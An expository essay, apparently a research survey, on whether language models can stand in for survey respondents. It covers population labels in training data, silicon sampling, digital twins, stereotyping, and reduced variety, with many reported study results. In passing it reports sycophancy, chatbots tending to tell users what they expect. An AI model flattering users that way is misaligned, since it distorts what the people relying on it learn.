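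This robustness has drawbacks and limits. Mancelle-3B scored slightly below a comparable model on general benchmarks, which Castillo and colleagues attribute to training on the same text nearly ten times. Labelling enough text for a single pass would have taken about half as much computation as the training. An attacker who can write directly into the model's internal states can still remove most of the steering. When the user sets no labels, the model fills the channel with its own forecast of what comes next, so it is again inferring from context.

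In a survey, a channel like this could keep a question's wording from changing the group that answers. But the 844 features describe what a text contains, not who wrote it.

### Sites are not groups

The labels that developers use today also lack information about the author. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a large open model, describes putting the content type, language, domain and source in front of each training document.

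Suppose that 30 of B's 50 documents come from a community site for B, and 24 of those support the policy. The other 20, of which 11 support it, come from a general forum where everyone in A also writes. Support is then 80% among documents labelled with the community site and 30.5% among those labelled with the forum. These figures are correct for the sites, but neither matches the 70% support in B. Treating the two sites as the two groups gives 55% for the target population instead of 50%, and no label in this corpus separates the 20 members of B who wrote on the forum from the members of A.

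Some researchers use sites as stand-ins for groups. *Suum Cuique* (2022) trained classifiers on comments from Reddit forums to represent the language of Native American, South Asian and other communities. It acknowledges that the forums don't include all members of these communities but treats them as fairly representative of how members use language. That may be good enough for vocabulary, which members of a community tend to share, but it is a much bigger assumption for opinions.

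The closest test to population targeting used countries. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) trained models on English-language news, with and without labels for the web address, country and continent. It then asked questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census, and named the country in the prompt for both kinds of model. It counted how often a model switched its preference to the right answer for each country in a pair. At 3 billion parameters, the model trained with labels switched correctly on 24.1% of pairs and the one trained without them on 21.4%. The labels added less than 3 points, and both models failed on over three quarters of pairs.

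The labelled model was also 8.4 points more accurate on opinion survey questions from many countries. This is encouraging, but accuracy measures whether the model picked the right answer, not whether it predicted the right share of people giving each answer. The web address alone gave most of the benefit. An address reveals a lot about a newspaper, but the people who write for a country's newspapers are a small and unusual part of its population. Mukherjee and colleagues warn against treating geographic labels as a proxy for a person's identity or values.

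Developers could try to guess the missing author attributes from the text. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading language models on texts by authors of known age whose style didn't fit the stereotype for that age. The models misjudged ages, and their stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. These texts were chosen to be hard, and in ordinary text formal writing often does come from older people. But a classifier that relies on the stereotype will mislabel the people who don't fit it. If half of group B's authors write just like group A's, as in the earlier example, the label "group B" will go only to the other half, and the model will learn that B is 92% in favour.

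### Variety within a label

A perfect predictor would reproduce the 70–30 split within B as well as its majority view, but the way people sample text from models often distorts that split. If the user always takes the most likely answer, every simulated member of B supports the policy. Keskar and colleagues recommend something close to this because they had factual questions in mind, such as the capital of Australia, where any variation is an error. Korbak and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which would turn B's 70% into 77%. (This temperature sharpens a model's probabilities and is unrelated to the one that sets the shares of languages.) Reading the model's probabilities directly or sampling at a temperature of 1 avoids this distortion when estimating shares.

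Training with tags may also narrow the output a little. Korbak and colleagues found that their tagged model used a slightly less varied vocabulary than an ordinary one. They wanted some of this narrowing, because text under the "good" tag leaves out whatever the scorer marked as bad.

A broad label also hides differences inside the group. If B has equal numbers of young and older members, and 90% of the young and 50% of the older ones are in favour, conditioning on the label gives 70%, which is wrong for both. Soni, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Pre-trained Human Language Models*, make the same point about labels such as "over 45", since "not all 45-year-olds write the same way". They compared training with group attributes, with the traits of individual authors and with both, and found that no approach was best on all five of their tasks.

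Developers might recover some of this variety by showing a model several people's answers to the same prompt. *Learning to vary* (2025) fine-tuned two models on a small dataset in which several people had guessed the next word of the same passage, and both became better at reproducing the spread of human guesses. The paper notes that this may be hard to extend from single words to whole texts, and datasets with many answers to one prompt are expensive and scarce.

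### What a corpus would have to record

A label could stand for a population only if it recorded the author attributes that the user cares about, such as age group, region or education. These attributes would have to come from the authors or a reliable record, not from a guess based on style. Web corpora almost never contain this information, and collecting it for billions of documents would be a serious invasion of privacy.

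Developers would also need to account for how much each person writes. A model trained on labelled text learns how common each view is among the documents with that label, so a prolific author counts many times. On a platform like Twitter, where an active minority writes nearly all the posts, text labelled as coming from American adults would mostly reflect that minority's views. An identifier for each author, even an anonymous one, would let developers give every author the same total weight.

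For a label to represent a group accurately, the people who wrote the documents under it would have to resemble the group as a whole. *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (2024) argues that a language model is only as valid as its corpus is representative of the variety of language the model is meant to capture. When documents are labelled, this applies to each label separately. Self-censorship would bias the answer for the label "group B" just as it biases a weighted estimate. More precise labels will help only if they record whatever made people keep quiet.

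Finally, each label would need enough text behind it. When Mukherjee and colleagues left one continent out of training, the model predicted that continent's news worse, with or without labels. Getting enough text is harder for combinations of attributes, as it is in survey weighting. A language model has some advantage here, because it might learn how young people differ from old people in one group and apply that to another. Developers would need real answers to check whether it did so accurately.

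Surveys with open-ended questions come closest to such a corpus, because survey organizers already record who answered and how respondents were chosen. But they contain very little text compared with the web. A developer might train on web text with ordinary labels first and add survey answers with author labels at the end, but the results of Korbak and colleagues suggest that labels introduced late in training have a weaker effect.

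## Asking a model to answer as a given population

Unlike source labels, which a developer must attach before training, population prompting works with any finished chatbot because the user puts the description in the prompt. A typical prompt is "You are a 40-year-old woman with a college degree", followed by a survey question. Repeating this for many descriptions is called silicon sampling.

### From descriptions to a national figure

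The procedure is the pollsters' poststratification with a model in place of the respondents. The model answers the question as someone from each cell, usually several times, and the researcher averages the results by population size:

estimate = Σ (N_j / N) × m_j.

Here N_j / N is cell j's share of the population and m_j is the share of the cell's simulated respondents who support the policy. To check the method, researchers often copy the attributes of everyone in a real survey instead, so that the simulated and real samples have the same mix of people.

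In Gelman's "Mister P", m_j is based on the answers of people who were asked that question in a survey. In silicon sampling, m_j comes from associations the language model learned from text, and weighting by census shares can't correct m_j if it is wrong.

The table shows three ways a model might get groups A and B wrong, and how each affects the estimate for two target populations.

| | Support in A | Support in B | Estimate if half are A | Estimate if 80% are A |
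|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 30% | 70% | 50% | 38% |
| Model exaggerates the difference | 15% | 85% | 50% | 29% |
| Model pulls both groups towards the middle | 45% | 55% | 50% | 47% |
| Model always gives the group's majority view | 0% | 100% | 50% | 20% |

All three faulty models get the evenly split population exactly right because their errors for A and B are equal and opposite. In a population that is 80% A, two of them are off by 9 points and the third by 18. A silicon sample can therefore match a national poll and still be wrong about every group in it.

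### The original claim and an early reply

Argyle, Busby and colleagues introduced silicon sampling in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They described a language model as a "complex reflection of the many various patterns of association" between ideas, attitudes and contexts (quoted in Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026, *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*). If a model associates different opinions with different kinds of people, describing one kind of person to it should bring out that group's opinions. Argyle and colleagues called this property algorithmic fidelity. They tested it mainly on voting, using descriptions of respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. The simulated votes closely matched the real ones.

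Vote choice is a favourable test, however. The descriptions included party and political ideology, which between them nearly settle how most Americans vote.

Bisbee and colleagues, in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (2024), gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo descriptions of people that combined demographic and political characteristics, then asked how warmly each simulated person felt towards various social and political groups. The average answers were close to those in the real survey, but the simulated answers varied less, and regressions on the two sets of data often gave different coefficients. In the example with A and B, the regression coefficient for group membership is the 40-point gap in support. The model that pulls both groups towards the middle would shrink it to 10 points without changing the average.

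The same prompt also gave noticeably different results three months later. Companies update or withdraw their models, so another researcher may be unable to reproduce a silicon sample even with the original prompts.

### The case for simulation

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue for continuing this research in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, citing three results. In one, GPT-4 predicted the outcomes of 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans and accounted for 91% of the variation in average effects, after an adjustment for measurement error. In another, researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans and gave each transcript to a model, which then predicted that person's survey answers 85% as accurately as the person's own answers from two weeks earlier did. For example, if people repeat their own answer 80% of the time, the model would be right 68% of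 the time. In the third, a model that researchers had trained further on data from 160 psychology experiments outperformed existing models of human cognition.

These studies are impressive, but none estimates what share of a population holds a view. An experiment measures the difference between two versions of a question or message, so an error that affects both equally cancels out. If a model overstates support by 10 points with and without a persuasive message, its estimate of the message's effect is still correct. The interview study avoids the selection problem in the usual way, by starting from a representative sample of real people.

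Anthis and colleagues name five problems that simulations must overcome. The first is a lack of diversity. In one game, each player picks a number from 11 to 20 and wins that many points, plus 20 if the number is one below the opponent's. People's choices vary widely, with a median of 17, while language models nearly always choose 19 or 20.

The second problem is bias, which they define as systematic error about particular groups, a different meaning from the everyday one. About 90% of Fortune 500 chief executives are men, so a model that simulates equal numbers of men and women in that job, perhaps because its developer trained it to avoid stereotypes, is less accurate. A model that simulates mostly male pharmacists is also inaccurate, since 60% of American pharmacists are now women.

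Sycophancy, the tendency to please the user, is a third problem. Developers train chatbots to be agreeable, and GPT-4 was more trusting than people in trust experiments. Anthis and colleagues expect sycophancy to be harder to remove than the other side effects of post-training because it follows directly from rewarding answers that users like.

They call the fourth problem alienness, meaning that a model can give humanlike results by a process unlike a human's. On personality questionnaires, models reproduce the broad patterns but get individual questions wrong, and the correlations between their personality traits are much too strong. The last problem is generalisation. Most tests use well-known questions and well-studied populations, but simulation would be most valuable for questions nobody has asked yet.

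They also doubt the standard prompt. A description like "You are a 40-year-old Hispanic man" is meant to elicit what such men think, but it may equally lead the model to write like a blog post about ethnicity, where those words are more common. A chatbot trained to please users may also give the answer it has learned they expect from such a man. They suggest giving the model richer material, such as interviews or a person's own messages, or asking it to predict the answer as an expert would instead of playing the man. For now they recommend simulations for pilot studies and exploration, where a false lead does little harm.

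### Errors about particular groups

Pew Research Center tested the method against high-quality polls in September 2026, using digital twins, which are simulated respondents modelled on individual people from a profile of their characteristics. Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that the synthetic surveys estimated public opinion poorly overall, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Their chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* adds that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Pew isn't a neutral judge, since its business is interviewing people and it regards speaking to the public as essential to measuring opinion, but its findings agree with those of academic researchers.

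A model that always gives each group's majority view would produce both exaggerated differences and near-unanimous answers. It would turn the 40-point gap between A and B on the policy into a 100-point gap. On another question, where 65% of A and 80% of B agree, it would show everyone in both groups agreeing, which erases the 15-point gap.

The larger errors for Republicans and Black adults probably have several causes. Outsiders write much of the text about a group, and the corpus contains less writing by some groups than by others. Models also seem to rely too heavily on party. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that models leaned strongly on partisan stereotypes, with much less sign that they used a respondent's other characteristics. A simulated Black Democrat would then answer much like any other Democrat, even on questions where Black and white Democrats disagree. Kennedy and colleagues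 also found that models struggled with rarer subgroups, although companies often advertise access to such groups as a strength of the method. In a May 2026 Q&A, Pew Research Center had already pointed to studies in which simulated respondents relied on stereotypes and misjudged Republican views.

Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* found that a system called THESEUS pulled every party group towards an even split instead of exaggerating the group's views. The system's error was 6.6 points for the public overall, but 13.8 for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. Verasight sells access to panels of human respondents, so it gains if companies decide that simulated ones don't work. Still, its finding about parties is the reverse of Pew's finding about demographic groups, which would be odd if both were just looking for the most damaging result.

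The two findings can both be right, because the systems, prompts and questions differ, but they make correction harder. If all models exaggerated group differences by the same amount, a researcher could shrink the differences to correct for it. Instead, the researcher needs real answers from the groups in question to learn which way a given model errs.

### Too little disagreement

Lam and colleagues tested the method in Singapore, with a stronger model than Bisbee and colleagues used. Most earlier tests used American respondents, about whom English-language text is plentiful. The World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, had interviewed 2,012 people in Singapore, mostly face to face. Lam and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a description of each person with 14 attributes, including age, religion, ethnicity and the language spoken at home. They simulated each person's answers to 27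 questions about immigration and ethics 30 times, for 60,360 simulated respondents in all.

On average, the simulated mean was about 0.4 standard deviations from the real one, which Lam and colleagues call moderately faithful. Some errors were large, however. On a scale from 0 (disagree) to 2 (agree), real respondents averaged 1.24 on whether immigration fills important jobs. Simulated respondents averaged 2.00, so practically all of them agreed. Errors on immigration were roughly one and a half to two times as large as those on ethics.

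The simulated samples matched the variety of real answers much less well. Their standard deviation was about 24% of the real one, and they varied less than the real sample on every question. On eight of the 27, every simulated person gave the same answer. For example, they all gave theft, bribery and terrorism the lowest possible rating. Some of the human variety on such questions may come from people who misheard the scale or answered carelessly, but that can't explain why the simulated people all gave the same answer about whether immigration gives the poor a better living. On homosexuality, which is openly contested in Singapore, the simulated answers had about 70% of the real variety.

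Each simulated person also matched the real person behind it on only about 40% of answers. The simulation reproduced relationships between opinions poorly too. Lam and colleagues measured how strongly each pair of immigration answers went together among real people and among simulated ones. The correlation between the two sets of measurements was 0.28 to 0.42, compared with 0.998 when they resampled the real respondents.

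The researchers ran everything twice, once with small blocks of questions in separate prompts and once with the whole questionnaire in a single prompt. The single prompt took 50 hours of computing instead of 335, cost half as much, and was no less accurate. On 24 of the 27 questions, both versions missed the real average in the same direction. This suggests that most of the error comes from what the model has learned about Singaporeans, or from its post-training, and not from how the researchers asked the questions.

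Lam and colleagues also describe an earlier study of Singapore that found models were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian respondents and much less accurate for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44. We would expect such errors if a model inherits the selection bias in its corpus.

### People who do not exist

A silicon sample could get the share for every question right and still include people unlike anyone in the population. Suppose 100 members of group B answer two questions, one about the policy and one about the tax that pays for it. Seventy support both and 30 oppose both, so support is 70% on each question. If we simulate 100 people by drawing each person's two answers independently, we expect 49 to support both, 9 to oppose both and 42 to support only one. Expected support is still 70% on each question, but no real member of B supports only one.

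Matching every pair of questions would solve this case but not all cases. For example, a population might have four equally common types of voter and three proposals. One type rejects all three proposals, and each of the others accepts a different pair. Every proposal then has 50% support, and knowing someone's answer to one proposal doesn't help predict their answer to another. A method that reproduces only the shares and the pairwise relationships would generate all eight possible combinations of answers equally often, so half of its simulated voters would match no one in the population.

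Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measure this problem directly. They treat a respondent as a list of answers to 100 questions, and the distance between two respondents as the average difference between their answers. For each real person they find the closest simulated one. They then take the 95th percentile of these distances, which describes how badly the simulation misses the people it covers least well, and divide it by the same figure for the distances between real people:

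respondent coverage gap = (distance from real people to the nearest simulated person) / (distance from real people to the nearest other real person).

A value of 1 means the simulated people are as close to the real ones as a second human sample would be. Higher values mean some real people have no simulated counterpart nearby.

They applied this to 2,594 Americans from the World Values Survey and 5,453 from the 2024 American National Election Studies. They sorted the respondents into groups by up to eight attributes, kept groups of at least 100 people, and had each of six language models simulate 100 respondents per group. Each model answered one question at a time, given up to three of the simulated person's earlier answers. For comparison, they generated respondents with simple statistical methods that used each group's real answers.

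| How the respondents were produced | World Values Survey | Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Second human sample | 1.001 | 1.000 |
| Copula (matches shares and relationships between pairs) | 1.041 | 1.091 |
| Mixture of two types of respondent | 1.105 | 1.143 |
| Independent draws from the human answer shares | 1.158 | 1.250 |
| Six language models | 1.199–1.275 | 1.277–1.370 |
| Six language models, adjusted to the human answer shares | 1.126–1.150 | 1.178–1.232 |

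All six models did worse than independent draws, a method that ignores every connection between a person's answers. The statistical methods had an unfair advantage because they had access to each group's real answers and the models did not. Kumagae and Kaneko therefore treat the other rows as reference points, not as competitors. The last row shows the models' results after the same help, with their answers adjusted until every question has the right shares of each answer. The models still do worse than the copula and the two-type mixture, so wrong shares account for only part of the gap.

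A second ratio shows that the models failed in different ways. It measures how far each simulated person is from the nearest real one, again compared with the distance between real people. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.72 on the World Values Survey. Its simulated people were unusually close to some real person, but they clustered around typical profiles and missed less typical people. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B scored 1.21 on the Election Studies, meaning many of its simulated people resembled nobody in the data.

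Earlier measures would have missed much of this. One of them compares the correlations between questions across demographic groups. Independent draws scored 0.994 on it, close to the 0.995 that two halves of the real sample scored against each other. Kumagae and Kaneko prove that shuffling the answers to each question among the people in a group leaves this score unchanged. The shuffled respondents are imaginary, so the score can't distinguish them from real ones.

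Results improve slowly as the number of simulated people grows. With 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 real ones, independent draws reached 1.003, while the three models tested at that size were between 1.09 and 1.13. If that trend continues, those models would need roughly 500,000 to 700,000 simulated people per group to reach 1.

This matters for questions that combine answers, such as how many people support the policy but oppose the tax, or which kinds of customer a company should expect. Someone who only wants to know what share of B supports the policy can mostly ignore it. The measure also concentrates on people with unusual combinations of views, whom a simulation of typical people may leave out.

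### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Silicon samples do best on questions that pollsters ask often. Verasight first tested the method with a June 2025 poll of 1,500 American adults. Several models answered two common questions as each respondent, and a third about an issue that arose after the models' training data ended. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* summarizes the errors on common political questions as up to four points overall. Among subgroups, the errors averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest. According to Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, the models did badly on less familiar questions.

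THESEUS showed the same pattern. It came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people wanted to vote for in congressional elections. It was up to 12.8 points off on newer or less prominent questions.

One possible explanation is that the model has memorized the answer. News sites have reported Trump's approval rating constantly for years, so a model can learn the usual figure from the corpus. A silicon sample that repeats this figure adds nothing to the human polls it came from, and it will miss the next change in opinion. The other explanation is that the model relies on partisan stereotypes, as Kennedy and colleagues found. These stereotypes give nearly the right rating because almost all Democrats disapprove of Trump and most Republicans approve, but they will help little on questions that don't divide the parties.

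If silicon samples do well because of party information, they should also work on a new question, as long as it is sharply partisan and the description states the person's party. If they do well because of memory, they should fail on that question. The third question in Verasight's first test only partly separates the two explanations, since it was new but not chosen for being polarised.

Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared synthetic polls with the results of 14 races in November 2026, which no model could have memorized. The root mean square error on the margin between the two main parties was 8.3 points for the synthetic polls and 6.4 for the average of real polls on the same day, which wasn't very accurate either. Elections should suit the method fairly well, because a state's mix of party supporters predicts much of its result.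 With only 14 races, one or two bad misses could explain much of the difference, so this is weak evidence that synthetic polls are always worse. But it doesn't support replacing real polls with them.

### Larger models and longer profiles

The evidence is mixed on whether better models would fix these failures. Kennedy and colleagues found that larger models generally did better, though their answers could change a lot when the prompt was reworded without changing its content. Kumagae and Kaneko tried two stronger models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the Election Studies, both beat independent draws by at most 0.016 and did worse than the copula. On the World Values Survey, Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better than the smaller Gemini model. Both models' answers also clustered more tightly around typical profiles, and letting a model reason for longer before answering had the same effect. Similarly,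 Lam and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's answers had tolerable averages but poor variety.

Verasight found that newer models, combinations of models and live news did not improve THESEUS, and some of these changes made it worse. Raising the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 cut the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. A larger simulated sample, like a larger corpus, reduces only chance error.

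Longer profiles have worked better, though not consistently. When Kumagae and Kaneko showed the models all of a simulated person's earlier answers instead of at most three, the coverage gap fell for every model on both surveys. In two of the twelve cases it fell clearly below the gap for independent draws, but never below the copula's. The earlier answers came from the model itself, so they made each simulated person more consistent but added no facts about anyone.

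Real answers or interviews add facts, as in the study of 1,052 interviewed Americans, but that result measures accuracy one question at a time. Kumagae and Kaneko note the interview researchers' warning that such simulations can predict individual answers well and still misrepresent how attitudes go together across the sample. In Verasight's second report, richer profiles did not reliably help. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a study in which digital twins did not yet reproduce the views of the people they were modelled on.

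Toubia and his colleagues (2025) combined the two approaches by building digital twins on Centaur, a model trained on 160 psychology experiments. The twins' performance was unsatisfactory overall, so Centaur's good results on other human data evidently didn't carry over to this study. The researchers suspect the cause is the older Llama model underlying Centaur, or the difference between their questions and the experiments it was trained on.

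Gallup, one of the oldest polling companies, is now testing the interview approach. Starting in autumn 2025, about 1,000 members of its panel gave in-depth interviews, from which Gallup built simulated respondents. It has begun checking how well they predict real answers and will consider wider uses only if the evidence supports them, such as testing how groups might react to something new before paying for a full survey. A simulated panel still depends on the original interviews being representative, and it goes out of date as the people interviewed change their minds. Anthis and colleagues suggest adding recent news to the prompt to keep the simulation current, but this did not help THESEUS.

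## Text written about a group and text written by its members

A population prompt puts words such as "a blind person" in front of a question. In the training text, those words occur mostly in documents that discuss blind people, many of them written by sighted people. Blind people also write about food, football and their jobs, but they seldom mention their eyesight when they do, so nothing connects those documents with the phrase. A prompt that names a group may therefore lead the model to imitate writing about the group instead of the way its members write.

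### Two different conditions

A user wants P(text | the author belongs to B). The prompt supplies something closer to P(text | the text mentions B), which mixes two kinds of author:

The distribution of text that mentions group B is a mixture of what members write and what outsiders write, each weighted by the share of those texts they wrote: P(text | mentions B) = P(member | mentions B) × P(text | member, mentions B) + P(outsider | mentions B) × P(text | outsider, mentions B).

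Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 documents in the example mention group B and attribute a view of the policy to it. Members of B wrote 10 of these, and 8 of the 10 support the policy. Members of A wrote the other 40, and 38 of those portray B as supporting it. A perfect predictor conditioned on the mention therefore gives 92% support (46 out of 50), although support in B is 70%. In this example members are nearly five times as likely as outsiders to mention the group (20% against 4%), but outsiders write four fifths of the mentions because there are so many more of them.

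If a developer knew who wrote each document, the usual weights of 10 and 0.526 would lower the 92% to 83%, and a training label for the author's group would give 70%. But web corpora rarely record the author, so a developer who can only search for the phrase has to give both kinds of document the same extra weight, which leaves the answer at 92%.

Writing the prompt in the first person might help a little. "I am a member of group B" is a fair sign that a member is writing, whereas members have little reason to describe themselves with the usual persona prompt, "You are a member of group B".

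### Members and their imitators

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested whether models resemble a group's members or outsiders who imitate them. The study recruited 3,200 people online, 200 for each of 16 American identities, such as Black women, baby boomers and people with impaired vision. Half of each 200 were members of the group who answered as themselves, and the rest were non-members who answered as they imagined a member would. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, were told to speak from the perspective of each identity and answered the same questions.

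One question asked what it is like to be a member of the group in America today. Others covered political topics on which the groups tend to differ, such as immigration and gun regulation, or asked people to explain whether a message was offensive. Because all the answers were free text, there was no single obvious way to measure closeness, so the researchers used six. Two measures count the words and word pairs that answers share, and two compare numerical representations of their meaning. In each of these pairs, one measure averages over all pairs of answers and the other uses only the nearest answer. The last two place every answer on a five-point scale and compare the averages and the distributions. Before applying the text measures, the researchers removed phrases such as "as a woman" that would have revealed the persona.

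For the question about life in America, six measures and four models give 24 comparisons per group. The models were significantly closer to the imitators in 23 of them for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On the political questions, which give 48 comparisons per group, the models were significantly closer to the imitators in 32 for non-binary people, 27 for people with impaired vision, 27 for people aged 18 to 26 and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. In the role of someone with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote that it might view immigration differently because it could not fully see pictures of crowds at the border. The pattern did not appear on the offensiveness questions because the personas barely changed the answers.

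Wang and colleagues suggest that the problem is worst for groups that outsiders mention more often than members do. White Americans, for example, rarely mention their own race, while other people do mention it. This hypothesis would explain the 23 out of 24, but they did not count who wrote the mentions in any training corpus.

There are also reasons to treat the counts with some caution. In many cases the members' and imitators' answers did not differ significantly, so model output being closer to one set than the other may mean little. Some participants had also apparently used a chatbot to write their answers. One of the researchers read eight sets of 100 answers and judged that 8 of the people imitating women and none of the women had done so, as had 6 of the people imitating non-binary people and 2 of the non-binary people. Chatbot use by imitators would make their answers look more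 like model output, especially on measures that use only the nearest answer. For men and millennials, the members seemed to use chatbots more than the imitators did.

### What post-training changes

If the training text were the only cause, base models would have the same problem as chatbots, because they learn from the same text. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 11 models, each as a base model and as a chatbot. The models rated how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite work emails were and how intimate tweets were, on five-point scales. The paper also had 43,402 ratings of the same texts from 971 people of known gender, age, race and education. It measured how close each model's probabilities for the five answers came to a group's ratings, first without a profile and then with one such as "you are Black".

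The profile brought the base models' ratings slightly closer to those of every group. With the post-trained models, it improved the match for White people, men and people whose highest qualification was a college degree or a high school diploma, but worsened it for Black and Asian people, women and people with graduate degrees. The largest loss was 0.033, for Black annotators, on a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1. This is equivalent to moving about 13% of the model's probability one step along the rating scale, away from the group's real answers. On offensiveness alone, the loss was 0.074 for Black annotators and 0.087 for Black women.

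A change in the score doesn't show whether the model has learned anything about the group. To test this, Occhipinti and colleagues compare the group's real deviation, which is how far its average rating lies from the average of all annotators, with how far the profile moves the model's average rating. If the model represents the group faithfully, the two should be about equal. The table gives both for offensiveness, with the five-point scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

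| | White | Black | Asian | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real deviation | −0.018 | +0.052 | −0.003 | +0.006 | +0.003 |
| Shift in base models | −0.070 | +0.005 | −0.031 | −0.044 | −0.026 |
| Shift in post-trained models | −0.026 | +0.080 | +0.010 | −0.004 | +0.039 |

Black annotators found the comments more offensive than average, and the post-trained models exaggerated the difference by about half. Women's ratings were almost the same as everyone else's, but the models still raised their ratings for women. The errors appear to reflect a stereotype of who takes offence.

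The base models did not capture the groups' views especially well either. Without a profile they rated the comments as too offensive, and most profiles happened to lower their ratings, which brought them closer to those of annotators in general. Still, their ratings under Black and White profiles differed by 0.075, close to the real difference of 0.070, whereas the post-trained models' ratings differed by 0.106. Black annotators found the emails slightly more polite than White annotators did, but both kinds of model showed the opposite difference.

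So the training text can't be the whole explanation, and post-training seems to add a stereotype of its own, at least when models judge offensiveness. One possible reason is sycophancy, because people may expect a Black respondent to object more. Base models are still not the better choice, because without a profile the post-trained models were 0.077 closer to the human ratings, while a profile improved the base models by only 0.014 on average. But post-trained models without a profile are not neutral, since they matched White and college-educated annotators best.

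A study of Dutch shows a similar exaggeration. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) asked seven models to rate a street variety of Dutch, both as insiders and as outsiders. As insiders, all seven rated it more favourably than Standard Dutch, although people generally rate standard languages higher. The models clearly distinguish the two perspectives, but their insider ratings may reflect how outsiders imagine a loyal insider would answer.

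*Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) seems to support the opposite conclusion. Models given the persona of a targeted group identified hate speech against it more accurately than models given an outsider's persona, and longer, more detailed personas reduced the difference in errors between the two. But the models were scored against one correct label for each text, not against the spread of a group's ratings. In two of the paper's comparisons, the model without a persona missed 33% and 62% of the hateful texts. A persona that only makes a model more likely to label text as hateful would improve such a score, whether or not it resembles the group.

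### Names and interviews

Because the phrase that names a group is part of the problem, Wang and colleagues replaced "a Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre, reasoning that people's names appear next to their writing far more often than their race does. This often brought the models' answers closer to those of real Black men and women, though a gap remained, and it did not help for Black men in one of the four models. Names made less difference for White people. They also can't help with the two groups the models misrepresented most consistently, because you can't tell from a name that someone is non-binary or has impaired vision.

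Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, compared nine persona formats from earlier research. A prompt could assign the role directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), ask the model to think of such a person, or present a short interview in which the person states their gender and race. It could indicate the group with a title and surname, a plain description, or a category and value, as on a form. Five open models then wrote self-descriptions and social media profiles as members of 15 groups, and answered 100 survey questions as members of eight.

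The measure of stereotyping was the number of words that a model used significantly more for a group than for White people or men. Self-descriptions of Black personas disproportionately used words like "resilience" and "strength", and those of non-binary personas used "gender" and "identity". Names and interviews produced the fewest such words in all five models. They also nearly eliminated cases where models answered an English prompt in another language, which happened almost only with Hispanic personas.

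A model can avoid stereotyped words and still get a group's opinions wrong. On the survey questions, the model that matched people best was on average 0.14 away from the real distribution of answers with most formats, compared with 0.25 for random answers. An interview that stated the group openly reduced the distance to 0.12, but using names to indicate the group did not bring it below 0.14, even in an interview. Two larger models did worse than random answers. One of them, Llama-3.3-70B, put more than 99.9% of the probability on a single answer in 88% of cases.

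Occhipinti and colleagues also tried an interview format, and it made their post-trained models worse. The average effect of a profile fell by 0.020 and became negative for all 16 groups. The two results are compatible because Lutz and colleagues compared persona formats with one another, while Occhipinti and colleagues compared a profile with no profile. An interview may be the best persona format even if using no persona works better. The tasks also differ, as do the groups that fared worst. On the survey questions, the models came closest to Black respondents and were furthest from White ones.

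Names also cause problems because they carry information about class, age and country as well as race, and the models sometimes misinterpret them. Some surnames common among Black Americans led the models to describe people living in France.

### What a persona leaves out

A better format can't give a model facts it lacks or make it use the facts it has. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) studied the comments that Americans send to federal agencies about proposed regulations. They had models comment on the proposals in 558 cases and checked whether real commenters had made the same points. In some runs, the models wrote as a particular kind of commenter, such as a company, an advocacy group or a labour union.

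When told to write as a union, the models took a different stance but kept arguing about procedure and costs. About three quarters of the points in real unions' comments were about safety, compared with 6% of the models' points. On the points that both addressed, personas changed how often the GPT models agreed with real unions by at most 5 percentage points, compared with 10 to 18 for the Llama models.

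When GPT-5 had no help, 18.1% of the points it made matched a real commenter's. That share rose to 20.3% with personas and to 24.7% when the researchers gave the model facts taken from comments on other regulations. Spangher and colleagues conclude that the models lacked information rather than instructions. Their evidence for this is mixed, because the added facts also lowered the share of real points that GPT-5 covered from 37.8% to 28.6%. Personas raised that share to 60.4%, but mostly because the models wrote several times as much.

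They suspect that the regulation's legal language makes the models write more like lawyers, whatever the persona. They didn't test this, but it is consistent with how a formal questionnaire makes a model infer that the author belongs to group A.

Sometimes a model knows the facts about a group, as an observer would, and still doesn't answer like a member. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (Chen, 2026) gave models the profiles of 56 people with low vision, including their letter-chart score and diagnosis. The three strongest models mostly stopped reading at the print size that matched the letter score. People with damage to the centre of the retina often need larger print than that to read sentences, and a simple statistical formula using the same profile could partly predict who would. In another test, models told that they had blurred vision recognised objects in photographs as well as before. Yet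 when the three strongest models were asked how much such blur lowers people's accuracy, their estimates were between 80% and 98% of the real loss.

Asking the model for an estimate about the group may therefore work better than asking it to play a member. But the estimate draws on the same text about the group, including its mistakes. The models' estimates were badly wrong for some optical illusions, and identifying which ones required human data.

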